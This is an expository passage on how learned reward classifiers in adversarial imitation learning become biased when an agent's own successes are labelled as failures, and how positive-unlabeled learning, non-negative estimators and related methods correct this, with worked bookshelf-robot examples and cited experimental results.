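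Changing the form of the discriminator solves only part of the problem. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accept that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a lasting reward, because at the optimum it gives 0.5 to everything. Their method, AIRL, which VICE adapts, writes the discriminator as

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) ÷ (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

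Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and f is the part to keep as a reward. When D reaches 0.5, f can still differ between actions. Before then, equating this expression with the ideal classifier gives exp(f) = π(a|s) × p₊(s, a)/p_π(s, a), where the densities cover states and actions together. The factor π(a|s) cancels the agent's preference for particular actions within a state, but f still depends on how often the agent reaches that state. If the robot overuses slot A, f is therefore still too low there.

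The equilibrium proof also assumes that the discriminator reaches its ideal form after each change to the generator. A real discriminator can fall far short of this, as the memorised block positions show. Image generators have an advantage here too, because they control every pixel the discriminator receives. As Żołna, Reed and colleagues note, a robot can't change the room's brightness or where the objects started, so it may have no way to remove the difference the discriminator is using.

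*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of the labels directly. Its agents moved through a simple grid world, following written instructions such as going to a yellow key. The discriminator judged whole attempts, and the agent received its reward at the end of each one. In a diagnostic version, the team used the true outcome of each attempt to remove successes from the discriminator's negative examples, without showing that outcome to the agent.

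With those labels removed, the agents needed at least ten times less experience, while ordinary GAIL failed to solve any of the four levels. This is strong evidence that the labels can hurt when the goal is to complete the task, but it doesn't show that they are wrong when the goal is to reproduce the expert's behaviour.

### Treating generated images as unlabeled

GANs are a useful comparison because their generators are meant to match the examples and can do so. *On Positive-Unlabeled Classification in GAN* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2020) applies PU learning to GANs by treating the generated images as a mixture of good and bad ones. This requires assuming what share of them are good. Here η̂ denotes the assumed share and η the true share.

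In their analysis, the generator still ends up matching the real images, but the discriminator D settles at η̂ instead of 0.5. If η̂ were 0.7, every image would score 0.7. PU learning therefore changes the final score but doesn't prevent it from being the same for every image. When generated images are indistinguishable from real ones, all of them are good, yet D still treats 30% of them as bad. If η̂ also rose to 1, every image would score 1.

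Although the intended end point is the same, PU learning gave better results in practice. Guo and colleagues added it to four kinds of GAN and tested each on five image datasets. They measured how far the set of generated images was from a set of real ones using the Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better). PU learning improved 19 of the 20 results. For the standard GAN, the distance fell from 43.4 to 31.0 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and from 46.1 to 16.9 on pictures of cats. They used a single random seed, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is fairly convincing.

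That weakens the defence of PN training even where its equilibrium is the right target, since a real generator may never reach that equilibrium and the discriminator affects how close it gets. It doesn't show that a robot would complete more tasks, because the measure assesses matching rather than task completion.

The assumed share mattered as well. In most experiments, Guo and colleagues raised η̂ smoothly from 0.1 to 0.7 during training. They also compared this schedule with three others on the cat pictures:

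- Raising η̂ quickly from 0.3 to 0.7 gave the worst average result.
- Holding it at 0.3 was more stable and gave competitive results.
- Holding it at 0.5 started worst and finished best, with large swings in between.

They suggest that assuming a share of 0.5 worked badly at first because the true share of good images was still far lower. A robot learning from scratch has the same problem, since almost none of its early states are successes.

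## How does the reward change over a training run?

The scores so far assume that a fixed share of the visited states are successes. In a real run, that share starts near zero and grows as the agent learns, so the reward for the same image of a shelved book keeps changing. The new reward affects what the agent learns next, which changes the share again.

### Once more around the loop

Suppose the book robot's classifier is retrained on batches split evenly between success examples and visited states, and the reward is −log(1 − D). When 1% of the visited states are successes, the ideal classifier gives a shelved book a reward of 4.6. The policy learns to shelve the book more often, and the new images enter the buffer with the label "failure". By the time successes reach 40% of the visited states, the reward for the same image has fallen to 1.25. If the lower reward makes the policy worse,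 successes become rarer in the new data, the old ones eventually leave the buffer, and the reward for success rises again. The robot can then relearn the task and start the cycle again.

The formula for the ideal classifier explains why the reward falls, but not why the policy gets worse. A shelved book still receives a higher reward than any failure, so an agent that simply preferred the higher reward would keep shelving books. The policy must get worse for another reason, such as a cut-off that removes the remaining difference in reward or a learning algorithm that adapts too slowly as the reward changes.

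The reward can fall even without a classifier. In *SQIL*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019) gave a reward of 1 to every step of an expert's demonstrations and 0 to every step the agent took. As the agent comes to act like the expert, its buffer fills with expert-like steps that have a reward of 0, so the effective reward for copying the expert decays. Drawing half of each batch from the demonstrations keeps this effective reward from falling below 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the weight on the agent's own data. With the default λ of 1, the minimum is 0.5, which is also the ideal classifier's score for a success at η = 1. Reddy and colleagues found that the decay did no harm if they stopped training once the loss had settled.

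Without balanced batches, the reward has no such floor. *MURAL* gives an exact formula for a cautious type of classifier that learns each state's score separately and stays close to 0.5 where it has little data. If a state appears G times among the success examples and N times among the visited states, its reward is (G + 1)/(N + G + 2). The reward for a book placement that appears 10 times in the examples starts at 0.92, then drops to 0.5 after 10 visits and 0.10 after 100. A state that appears in neither group gets 0.5, so once the agent has visited a success more often than it appears in the examples, an unknown state gets a higher reward. This bonus for unfamiliar states is meant to make the agent explore. The practical version of the method also balances the two groups and generalises between similar states, which should reduce the drop in reward for successes.

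### Value estimates that lag behind

Many of these agents have a second network, the critic, which estimates the total future reward for taking an action in a state. The policy learns to choose actions with high estimates. The critic's training target is the reward for the current step plus its own discounted estimate for the next step. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) points out that both parts of this target change during training when the reward is learned. Recomputing stored rewards from the latest classifier, as the bookshelf system does, updates only the first part.

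An exaggerated example shows how this could mislead the robot. Suppose it is holding the book in front of the slot. Placing the book ends the attempt and earns 4.6, every other step earns nothing, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%. The critic values placing the book at 4.6 and backing away at 3.7, because backing away delays success by two steps. If the reward for success then drops to 1.25, the critic can immediately correct its estimate for placing the book, because that estimate depends only on the reward. Until the correction spreads to its other estimates, backing away still appears to be worth 3.7, so the policy shifts towards it. In practice the reward falls gradually, so the error at any one time would be much smaller.

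Rescaling the rewards doesn't solve this. Blondé and colleagues tried two methods that normalise an agent's returns using running statistics. Neither improved on the basic system, and both did significantly worse on two simulated legged robots. They attribute this to the statistics including outdated rewards, which slows the critic down when it needs to adapt quickly.

### The AGILE experiment

Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) described the problem early and clearly in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, and measured its effects. Their system, AGILE, trains an agent to follow 990 instructions, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square, in a 5-by-5 grid of coloured blocks that it can pick up and put down.

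Each success example pairs an instruction with an image of a grid that satisfies it. The negatives are states the agent visited, each paired with the instruction the agent had at the time. The classifier scores the image and instruction together, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if the score exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

Every episode lasts 30 steps, even if the agent succeeds sooner, so a good agent finishes early and stays where it is. If it finishes in 10 steps, about two-thirds of its states are successes, and all of them get the label "failure". Bahdanau and colleagues argue that this mislabeling makes the classifier less accurate, which makes the policy worse.

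Visited states used as negatives can include successes, so the training procedure filters them. Before each update, the classifier scores a sample of visited states. The procedure discards the highest-scoring ones as probable successes and keeps the remaining share, ρ, as negatives. Each batch contains 128 negatives, so at ρ = 25% the procedure samples 512 states and discards the top 384. If the classifier ranks states correctly, this removes every success as long as successes make up no more than 75% of the sample. For the agent that finishes in 10 steps, successes make up two-thirds of the sample, so ρ = 50% would still leave successes as a third of the negatives.

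With ρ = 25%, the agent reached a 99.5% success rate. An agent trained on the true reward reached 99.9%, but only with an added reward-prediction task. Without that task, it learned more slowly than AGILE. Larger values of ρ sped up learning at first, but performance began to deteriorate after 100–200 million steps. In preliminary experiments, using every visited state as a negative kept the reward model from learning properly.

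The harm appeared late and depended on how many high-scoring states stayed among the negatives, which fits the feedback loop well. This evidence is still indirect, because changing ρ also changes which failures the classifier trains on. Bahdanau and colleagues describe the decline but no later recovery, so the recovery half of the loop remains a prediction.

Surprisingly, false negatives stayed below 3% throughout, while false positives ran at 20–50% during the first 20 million steps, depending on ρ. False positives also increased over time for what Bahdanau and colleagues call "insufficiently small values of ρ". This presumably means values that were too large, since the reward model's accuracy declined at those settings. So the problem they measured late in training was mainly that failures earned rewards, rather than that successes stopped earning them.

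If the agent's successes match the examples, the ideal score for a success stays above the 0.5 cut-off until the agent visits only successes, which helps explain why false negatives were rare. But the formula doesn't predict the false positives. They may occur because conflicting labels on successes make it harder for a real network to learn to tell successes from near misses, though the experiment doesn't test this.

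Making ρ too small discards useful negatives. Near misses are the most informative negatives, but they are often the highest-scoring failures, so the filter discards them first. Early in training, when almost every visited state is a failure, ρ = 25% discards three-quarters of the sample for little benefit, which probably explains the slower start. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that early false positives may help by giving the agent easy rewards before it can complete the task.

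The filter can also keep retraining from correcting errors that the agent exploits, which is one of the main reasons to retrain a classifier. If the book robot found an angle that fooled the classifier and used it in half its images, those images would have some of the highest scores. A filter with ρ = 25% could discard them all, leaving no examples from which the classifier could learn to correct the error. Bahdanau and colleagues recommend tuning ρ for each task, but the same value is still used for the whole run, while successes may go from almost none of the buffer to most of it.

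### Current or historical negatives?

How quickly the reward changes depends on how far back in the run the negatives are sampled from. Suppose the book robot never succeeds in its first 10,000 actions, and after that 40% of its new states are successes. The table shows the class prior for three choices of negatives.

| Total actions | Latest 1,000 states | Latest 5,000 states | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
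| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11,000 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 12,000 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 15,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 20,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

After 12,000 actions, the ideal score for a success is 0.71 with the latest 1,000 states, 0.86 with the latest 5,000 and 0.94 with the whole history. A longer history delays the distortion because old failures dilute the new successes, but it also delays the recovery. If the robot stopped succeeding after 20,000 actions, the latest 1,000 states would contain no successes by action 21,000, but the whole history would still have a class prior of 0.16 at action 25,000.

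In theory, VICE needs negatives from the current policy, but using older ones often works well. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) took the discriminator's negatives from a replay buffer, which in effect mixes all the policies so far. The method worked without reweighting the stored steps to match the current policy. Combined with a learning algorithm that reuses old experience, it needed about a tenth as many interactions as earlier methods. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* compared more than 500,000 trained agents and found that the largest buffers of negatives worked best.

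A large buffer also contains more varied failures, so neither result shows that older negatives help by diluting mislabelled successes. AGILE's buffer held only 100,000 pairs in a run of 500 million steps, so its negatives came from fairly recent policies, which may be one reason it needed a filter.

Researchers training language models also have to choose between freezing a learned reward and updating it during training. In adversarial distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" model from its written answers. A discriminator learns to score the teacher's answer to a prompt above the student's, and its score becomes the student's reward. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) compared a frozen discriminator with one that kept training alongside the student. The student began to exploit the frozen discriminator after about 300 steps, writing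 answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while training with the updated one stayed stable for thousands of steps.

Updating the discriminator changes the reward. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, show that the ideal reward is again the logarithm of a density ratio, here between the teacher's answers and the negatives, plus a constant for each prompt. If all the negatives come from the current student, this ratio changes with every update to the student.

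For example, suppose the teacher gives one type of answer 80% of the time and another type 20% of the time, and the current student does the reverse. Then the difference in reward between the two types is 2.77. If recent versions of the student split their answers evenly, taking half the negatives from those versions reduces the difference to 2.01. The better answer still gets a higher reward, but the reward depends less on the student's current behavior.

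Ma and colleagues took half of each discriminator batch from a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons, covering about 16 training steps. This raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over using only current answers, on a scale where 50 means equal to the reference answer. Scores improved in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set, though the combinations weren't independent because they shared prompts. In one run of 748 updates, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once instead of six times. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) draws half of its discriminator's prompts from a buffer of all past answers, so that the discriminator can still recognize the kinds of answers that fooled it earlier.

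These results support using older negatives to stabilize a changing reward, but they don't show that older negatives would fix false negatives in a success classifier. The label "student", like GAIL's labels, is correct even for an excellent answer. The student's update also compares answers to the same prompt, so any drop in reward that affects them all equally cancels out. Ma and colleagues' discriminator could still distinguish student answers from teacher answers about 90% of the time, whereas a skilled robot's successes may look just like the success examples.

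Another approach changes the labels. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats a model's reasoning as a positive example when the model's final answer matches the expert's. This removes many false negatives but requires an expert answer for each prompt.

### When an attempt can end early

Positive rewards encourage the agent to prolong an attempt and negative ones encourage it to stop, because the agent normally gets zero reward once an attempt ends.

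Kostrikov and colleagues show that an ideal discriminator doesn't remove this bias. In their example, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another agent takes the same route but goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before reaching the goal. With an ideal discriminator for these two paths, the reward −log(1 − D) is 0.69 for each move from state 1 to state 2, 1.10 for reaching the goal and 0 for going back. With later rewards discounted by 1% per step, the total reward is 1.78 for the expert's path and 2.44 for the detour.

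The bias can look like successful learning. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot with a discriminator that always output 0.5, so it gave no information about the expert. Each attempt ended when the robot fell, so staying up longer earned more of the constant positive reward. The robot learned to stay up and reached about a third of the expert's performance.

If a task ends on success, a positive reward can make the agent stall, as in the earlier bookshelf example. A negative reward such as log D avoids this, which is useful if success is the only way to end the attempt. But if dropping the book also ends the attempt, and D is 0.01 in every failure state, carrying the book for ten more steps would give a total reward of about −46, while dropping it immediately would give only −4.6, so the agent would do better by dropping it. The log-odds reward can cause the same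 problem early in training, when the discriminator easily recognises the agent's states and gives them negative rewards.

A major advantage of ending an attempt on success is that each successful attempt adds only one success state to the buffer. If every attempt succeeds after 20 steps, the class prior is 0.05 and the ideal score for a success is 0.95. In a fixed-length episode, an agent that reaches a success state early and stays there can fill most of the buffer with mislabelled successes. But ending on success requires a reliable way to detect it, since a false positive would end the attempt too soon.

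Kostrikov and colleagues correct the bias by treating each finished attempt as if it continued forever in a special end state, whose reward the discriminator also learns. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, an agent using −log(1 − D) failed completely without this correction, despite having 600 human demonstrations, but learned quickly with the full method. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* reports that −log(1 − D) had a large advantage on tasks where longer episodes were better, and that adding the end state removed this advantage.

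A success classifier could use the same idea by continuing to give the success reward after the attempt ends. With a 1% discount per step, a success reward of 1.25 per step forever totals 125, while stalling forever at 0.105 per step totals 10.5. The robot would still gain by finishing, even after false negatives had reduced its reward. Kostrikov and colleagues use the same end state for every kind of ending, so a system where dropping the book also ends the attempt would need separate end states for success and failure. It would also have to keep the success end state out of the classifier's negatives, or the reward for finishing would fall again as the robot improved.

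## How does positive-unlabeled learning correct the classifier?

PU learning estimates how much the agent's successes add to the loss when they count as failures, and subtracts that amount.

### Subtracting the successes

In the late bookshelf sample, 400 of the 1,000 visited states are successes, with the book on the shelf. If all 1,000 are labeled failures, the total loss is the loss on the 600 real failures plus the loss on the 400 successes. Nobody knows which images are the 400, but their average loss can be estimated by labeling the 80 success examples as failures too and averaging the loss on those. Subtracting 400 times that average from the total gives an estimate of the loss on the real failures.

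To write this as a formula, let p₋(s) be the density of the failures among the visited states. If the agent's successes have the same distribution as the success examples, the visited states are a mixture:

p_π(s) = η p₊(s) + (1 − η) p₋(s)

Rearranging gives (1 − η) p₋(s) = p_π(s) − η p₊(s). The same subtraction works for averages. Write E₊, E₋ and E_π for averages over the success examples, the failures and the visited states. Then

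(1 − η) E₋[−log(1 − D)] = E_π[−log(1 − D)] − η E₊[−log(1 − D)]

The right-hand side, called the failure estimate below, can be computed from just the two groups of images and a value for η, without labelled failures.

Suppose η, the fraction of visited states that are successes, is 0.4, and the classifier outputs 0.9 for successes and 0.1 for failures. If every visited state is labeled a failure, the log loss is 2.303 on each success and 0.105 on each failure. The average over the visited states is 0.4 × 2.303 + 0.6 × 0.105 = 0.984. Subtracting the successes' contribution, 0.4 × 2.303 = 0.921, leaves 0.063, which is the real failures' contribution, 0.6 × 0.105.

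The full loss adds the usual penalty for giving success examples low scores:

R(D) = η E₊[−log D] + E_π[−log(1 − D)] − η E₊[−log(1 − D)]

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many random samples equals the loss that fully labelled data would give. Xu and Denil credit the idea to 2014 and 2015 work by Marthinus du Plessis and colleagues.

Minimising the loss separately for each state gives

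D(s) = η p₊(s) ÷ p_π(s)

This is the probability that a visited state that looks like s is a success. If no failure looks like a success, it equals 1 for every success and 0 for every failure, whatever the value of η. PN training gave a shelved book a score of 0.71 in the same situation. With the reward −log(1 − D) and scores capped at 0.99, the agent now receives 4.6 for the book instead of 1.25. The reward no longer falls as the agent improves, provided that the η in the loss tracks the true share.

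The subtraction does make the estimate noisier, especially when successes are common. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, give a condition under which PU learning has a better error guarantee than training with labelled failures:

η/√n₊ + 1/√n_π < (1 − η)/√n₋

Here n₊, n_π and n₋ are the numbers of success examples, visited states and labelled failures. With 80 success examples, the 1,000 visited states are about as useful as 950 labelled failures when η is 0.005, but only about as useful as 60 when η is 0.4. These figures are rough because the condition compares guarantees rather than actual errors and assumes a fairly simple model. Still, an operator who can quickly collect a few hundred varied failures has good reason to do so.

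### What memorising does to the loss

The subtraction works only if the classifier scores the success examples and the robot's own successes alike. A neural network can memorise 80 images, and its scores for them are then a poor guide to its scores for other shelved books.

Suppose a network gives 0.9999 to each success example and 0.01 to every visited state, including the successes. The estimated loss on failures is then 0.01 − 0.4 × 9.21 = −3.67, although the true loss can't be negative. Because −log(1 − D) has no upper limit, moving the examples' scores closer to 1 lowers the estimate further, so training rewards the network for memorising the examples.

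Kiryo and colleagues demonstrated the problem on handwritten digits. They trained a small network to separate even digits from odd ones using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled images, and its training loss fell below zero. On new images, its loss started lower than that of a network trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits, but ended higher. The loss used in the experiment can't exceed 1 for any image, so limiting the loss doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026), one of several later works that build on Kiryo and colleagues' remedy, repeats the warning that the estimate can fall far below zero.

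### Putting a floor under the failure estimate

The remedy is the non-negative PU estimator, which replaces a negative failure estimate with zero:

R̃(D) = η E₊[−log D] + max(0, E_π[−log(1 − D)] − η E₊[−log(1 − D)])

*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2020) proposed a simpler alternative that uses the absolute value of the failure estimate, so −3.67 becomes a penalty of 3.67. The table compares the losses for three classifiers when η is 0.4.

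| Classifier | Unbiased | With floor | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 0.99 for successes, 0.01 for failures | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Memorising: 0.9999 for examples, 0.01 for all visited states | −3.674 | 0.00004 | 3.674 |
| Memorising: 0.99 for examples, 0.842 for all visited states | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The floor removes almost all of the benefit of scoring every visited state 0.01, and the absolute value turns that benefit into a large penalty. But neither affects a network that scores every visited state 0.842, because its failure estimate is just above zero. That network gives a shelved book and a dropped one the same score, so a non-negative estimate doesn't prove that the classifier has learned the task. The method also relies on the network giving similar scores to similar images, which random cropping and other image changes during training can encourage.

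The training procedure computes the failure estimate on small batches, where it can be negative by chance. A batch of 50 visited states contains 20 successes on average, but about a third of batches contain 18 or fewer. With the classifier that gives 0.9 to successes and 0.1 to failures, those batches produce a negative estimate. Kiryo and colleagues therefore set a tolerance, β, and intervene only when the estimate falls below −β.

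When that happens, the algorithm takes a reversed step, which raises the failure estimate by lowering the scores of the success examples and raising those of the visited states. A setting between 0 and 1, called γ, controls the size of this step. The floor alone would leave only the term that raises the scores of the success examples, which would encourage more memorising.

The absolute-value version reverses the step automatically, so it doesn't need γ, and it keeps training on the success term at the same time. Hammoudeh and Lowd found its accuracy similar to or slightly better than the original's.

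The floor makes the estimator slightly biased because it can only raise the estimated loss. Kiryo and colleagues prove that, for any given classifier, this bias shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows. In the digit experiment, the network trained with the floor had the lowest final loss on new images.

### The reward-learning algorithm

Xu and Denil put this estimator inside the reinforcement learning loop and called the result PURL, for positive-unlabeled reward learning. The user chooses β and an assumed class prior, η̂, before training. In the imitation version, each pass through the loop has six steps:

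1. Draw a batch of expert states, which serve as the success examples, and a batch of transitions from the replay buffer.
2. Compute the failure estimate: the average of −log(1 − D) over the visited states, minus η̂ times its average over the success examples.
3. If the estimate is at least −β, update the classifier to reduce the full PU loss.
4. Otherwise, update the classifier to raise the failure estimate, ignoring the success term.
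5. Give each transition the reward −log(1 − D), using the score of the state it leads to.
6. Update the policy with these transitions and rewards.

Ordinary GAIL uses a single update in place of steps 2 to 4, which labels the visited states as failures. The rest of the loop is the same, so PURL is easy to add to an existing system. PURL leaves out γ, so it takes the reversed step at full size.

The version of PURL published at the Conference on Robot Learning in 2020 is a better basis for an implementation than the 2019 preprint by Xu and Denil, which has an error where it writes out the loss with logarithms. The preprint swaps the two groups inside the subtraction, so η multiplies the average over the visited states instead of the average over the expert's states.

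The same algorithm can check a separate reward model. The positives are then states whose true reward is known, and the classifier learns where the reward model's predictions are reliable. The agent receives the predicted reward if D exceeds 0.5, and no reward otherwise.

In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) used the unbiased loss without a floor for agents that learn only from stored data. To guard against memorising, they instead varied the images heavily and trained the reward model on only half of the unlabelled attempts, while the policy learned from all of them. Both this method and PURL keep η̂ fixed during training.

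### Rescaling a finished classifier

An older method leaves the training alone and corrects the scores afterwards. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, start from a single dataset in which a random share c of the positives have labels. For the bookshelf, this would mean picking 80 of the 400 successes in the buffer at random and labelling them, so c is 0.2. A classifier trained to separate labelled images from unlabelled ones ideally gives a shelved book 0.2, because one such image in five has a label. Dividing by c gives the correct answer of 1. In general,

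P(success | s) = P(labelled | s) ÷ c

Elkan and Noto estimate c, the fraction of positives that are labelled, by averaging the classifier's scores over labelled examples held back from training. In a test with 1,000 negatives and 500 positives, 20% of them labelled, 20 held-back examples gave an estimate of 0.193. The method works only if no negative looks like a labelled positive, an assumption Kiryo and colleagues call unrealistic.

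A success classifier normally has a different setup, because the person's 80 photographs come from outside the replay buffer. Researchers call this the two-sample or case-control setting. A similar correction is still possible. With balanced batches, the ideal PN classifier's odds, D/(1 − D), equal p₊(s)/p_π(s), so multiplying them by η gives the PU score:

P(success | s) = η × D(s) ÷ (1 − D(s))

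For the shelved book with a PN score of 0.71, the odds are 2.5, and 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.

The log-odds reward used by VICE therefore differs from the logarithm of the PU score only by log η, which is the same for every state. With ideal classifiers, switching to PU learning would only shift that reward up or down, though the shift can matter when attempts end early. The stronger reason for PU training is that real classifiers memorise examples and use differences in lighting, and rescaling can't undo either. If a PN classifier has learned to give the robot's successes a score of 0.01, rescaling at η = 0.4 lowers that to 0.004.

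Rescaling also requires the classifier's scores to be accurate probabilities. Elkan and Noto note that many types of classifier need an extra adjustment to produce them. Checking the scores' accuracy is difficult without labelled failures, but *Estimating Expected Calibration Error for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* introduces what it describes as the first way to estimate calibration error from PU data.

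If the 80 labelled images leave the buffer, 320 successes remain among 920 images, and η falls from 0.4 to 0.35. Many PU methods assume that the labelled images are still in the unlabelled set. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, corrected the mismatch by putting the labelled positives back into that set. In one test on CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of the non-negative estimator from 82.0% to 85.5%.

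Singh and colleagues' bookshelf system already does the equivalent by leaving confirmed successes in the replay buffer, which is where PU learning needs them.

With the same fix, the unbiased estimator reached 85.9% in that test, so the floor gave no advantage, possibly because the benchmark used separate validation data to choose the best version of each classifier. That may have excluded versions that had memorised their examples. A success classifier that keeps training alongside an agent has no obvious stopping point.

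### When the examples aren't a random sample

Both the subtraction and the rescaling assume that the success examples are "selected completely at random", as Elkan and Noto called it. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) states this condition as a requirement that the labelled and unlabelled positives have the same distribution. For the book robot, the person's photographs would have to look like a random sample of the robot's own successes.

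The robot's successes usually won't match the photographs. If the light differs, or the robot arm is out of view in the photographs, p₊(s) can be zero for all of the robot's successes, and the PU formula then gives them a score of 0, as PN training does. The floor offers some protection, because scoring every photograph 1 and every visited state 0 makes the failure estimate negative. But a network trained with the floor can still give every visited state the same score, as in the earlier example where that score was 0.842.

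The robot's preferences can also violate the assumption. In the earlier two-slot example, the photographs show slots A and B equally often, but the robot uses only A, and 80% of the states it visits are successes. The table shows how the PU formula divides those states.

| State | Share of visited states | Subtracted as successes (η p₊) | Left over as failures | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book in A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
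| Book in B | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | Approaches 1 |
| Book not on the shelf | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

A perfect placement in A scores 0.5, which is better than the 0.38 from PN training, but the correct score is 1. The formula assumes that half of the successes are in B, so it subtracts too little from A and treats half of the images there as failures. The "left over" column still adds up to 0.2, the true share of failures, so the total doesn't reveal the mistake.

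Because B's entry is negative, raising B's score lowers the unbiased loss without limit, even with unlimited data and no memorising. The floor stops this, but it can trigger the reversed step, which raises the scores of all visited states, including images of dropped books. A mismatch between the examples and the robot's successes could therefore create false positives as well as false negatives. The calculation doesn't show how often this happens with a real network, which can't set each state's score separately.

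### Correcting for biased examples

The robot's images alone can't show why A is more common than expected from the examples. The robot may prefer A, or some books that appear to be in A may be failures, such as a book about to tip over. Both explanations fit the data, so any correction needs more information or another assumption.

Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that labelled examples are often the easiest to obtain or the most obviously positive. Asking the user about the highest-scoring states, as Singh and colleagues did, probably creates a similar bias. Bekker and colleagues correct for it using the propensity score, which is the probability that a positive with given features is labelled. They give more weight to labelled examples of kinds that are rarely labelled.

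In the two-slot example, the right weights would count each photograph of A twice and ignore those of B. The PU score for A would then be 0.8 × 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1. But the classifier would get no direct evidence that B is also a success. Keeping the original weights in the term that rewards high scores for success examples could avoid this, because the derivation requires only the subtracted term to match the robot's successes. Both slots would then score 1 and failures 0.

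*PUe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same weights to both terms. It estimates the propensities with a second network, adding a penalty that discourages the network from scoring every labelled example near 1 and every unlabelled one near 0. On digit images with biased labels, this raised the accuracy of the non-negative estimator from 87.8% to 92.5%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose only from 82.5% to 83.3%, a gain about the size of the variation between runs. The estimated propensities can't be completely free of bias, and values too close to zero can make the final error large.

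A correction can also worsen performance when there is no bias to correct. In the benchmark by Wang, Wu and colleagues, where the labelled positives were a random sample, PUe scored 77.9% on a CIFAR-10 task and the uncorrected non-negative estimator scored 82.0%.

Other methods replace the propensity network with different information or assumptions:

- **Confidence scores.** Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, use a confidence score for each labelled positive, meaning the probability that an example with those features is positive. If a state that looks like a book in A is certain to be a success, the extra images of A must reflect the robot's preference. The method trains the classifier to rank positives above negatives, and it works in theory even if the confidence scores are only in the right order. It still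 requires every kind of success to have some chance of being labelled, so a robot that finds a new way to succeed would violate its assumptions.
- **A different threshold.** Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, avoid estimating propensities by making a new assumption about how positives get their labels. The two-slot example shows why moving the threshold can help. Failures score 0 and A scores 0.5, so a threshold of 0.25 would separate them correctly. A reward based on the score itself would still favour B.
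- **Stable failures.** Hammoudeh and Lowd allow the labelled positives to differ completely from the ones the classifier will meet. In exchange, they need two unlabelled datasets whose negatives have the same distribution, with the labelled positives matching those in one of the datasets. The book robot's failures change as it learns, from dropping the book on the floor to leaving it slightly crooked. If both successes and failures can change in any way, learning is impossible without further data or assumptions.

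These methods were developed for fixed datasets, but an agent's preferences can change throughout training, so any weights or threshold would have to change too.

A more direct solution is to have a person label a random sample of recently visited states. The successes in that sample meet the random-selection assumption, at least until the policy changes, and the labelled failures are useful too. Finding 80 successes takes about 200 labels when η is 0.4 and about 16,000 when η is 0.005, but when η is that low, treating every visited state as a failure does little harm.

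## Does the correction help agents learn?

PU learning has helped agents learn several simulated robot tasks, mainly hard ones where the discriminator takes camera images as input. It has made little difference where ordinary adversarial imitation already works well. Nearly all of these tests used full demonstrations, so the positives included images of an arm reaching for an object as well as images of the finished task.

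### Walking, lifting and stacking

Xu and Denil tested their method on three simulated tasks. A two-legged figure had to walk forward, and a robot arm had to lift a banana-shaped object from a tray or stack a red block on a blue one. An agent trained on the true reward supplied the demonstrations. The discriminator received only images, while the policy received exact measurements such as joint positions. This setup isolates the effect of the learned reward, but it makes the policy's job easier than it would be from images alone.

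They compared four versions of GAIL, with five trials of each:

- **GAIL without augmentation**, the original method.
- **GAIL with augmentation**, which randomly crops, flips and recolours the discriminator's images.
- **PUGAIL**, which adds the unbiased PU loss to the augmented version.
- **nn-PUGAIL**, which also puts a floor under the failure estimate.

| Task | Demonstrations | η̂ for nn-PUGAIL | GAIL with augmentation | nn-PUGAIL |
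|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 50 | 0.25 | Near expert | Near expert |
| Lifting | 50 | 0.5 | Slower, with a lower peak | Near expert at its peak |
| Stacking | 200 | 0.7 | Discriminator overfits from about 10 million steps | Much higher peak than GAIL, but below the expert |

All four versions did well at walking. On lifting, GAIL without augmentation overfitted from the start and the policy never learned the task. Augmentation let the policy learn it, and PU learning improved the results further.

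In the 2019 preprint, Xu and Denil wrote that treating the agent's states as unlabelled "largely eliminates" GAIL's overfitting. The conference version a year later is more cautious. It compares the methods' peak performance and reports that nn-PUGAIL tends to level off and eventually decline on the two arm tasks. Xu and Denil suspect that the floor works less well when the data keep changing and several networks are learning at once. They also say that how to choose a changing η̂ is an open problem.

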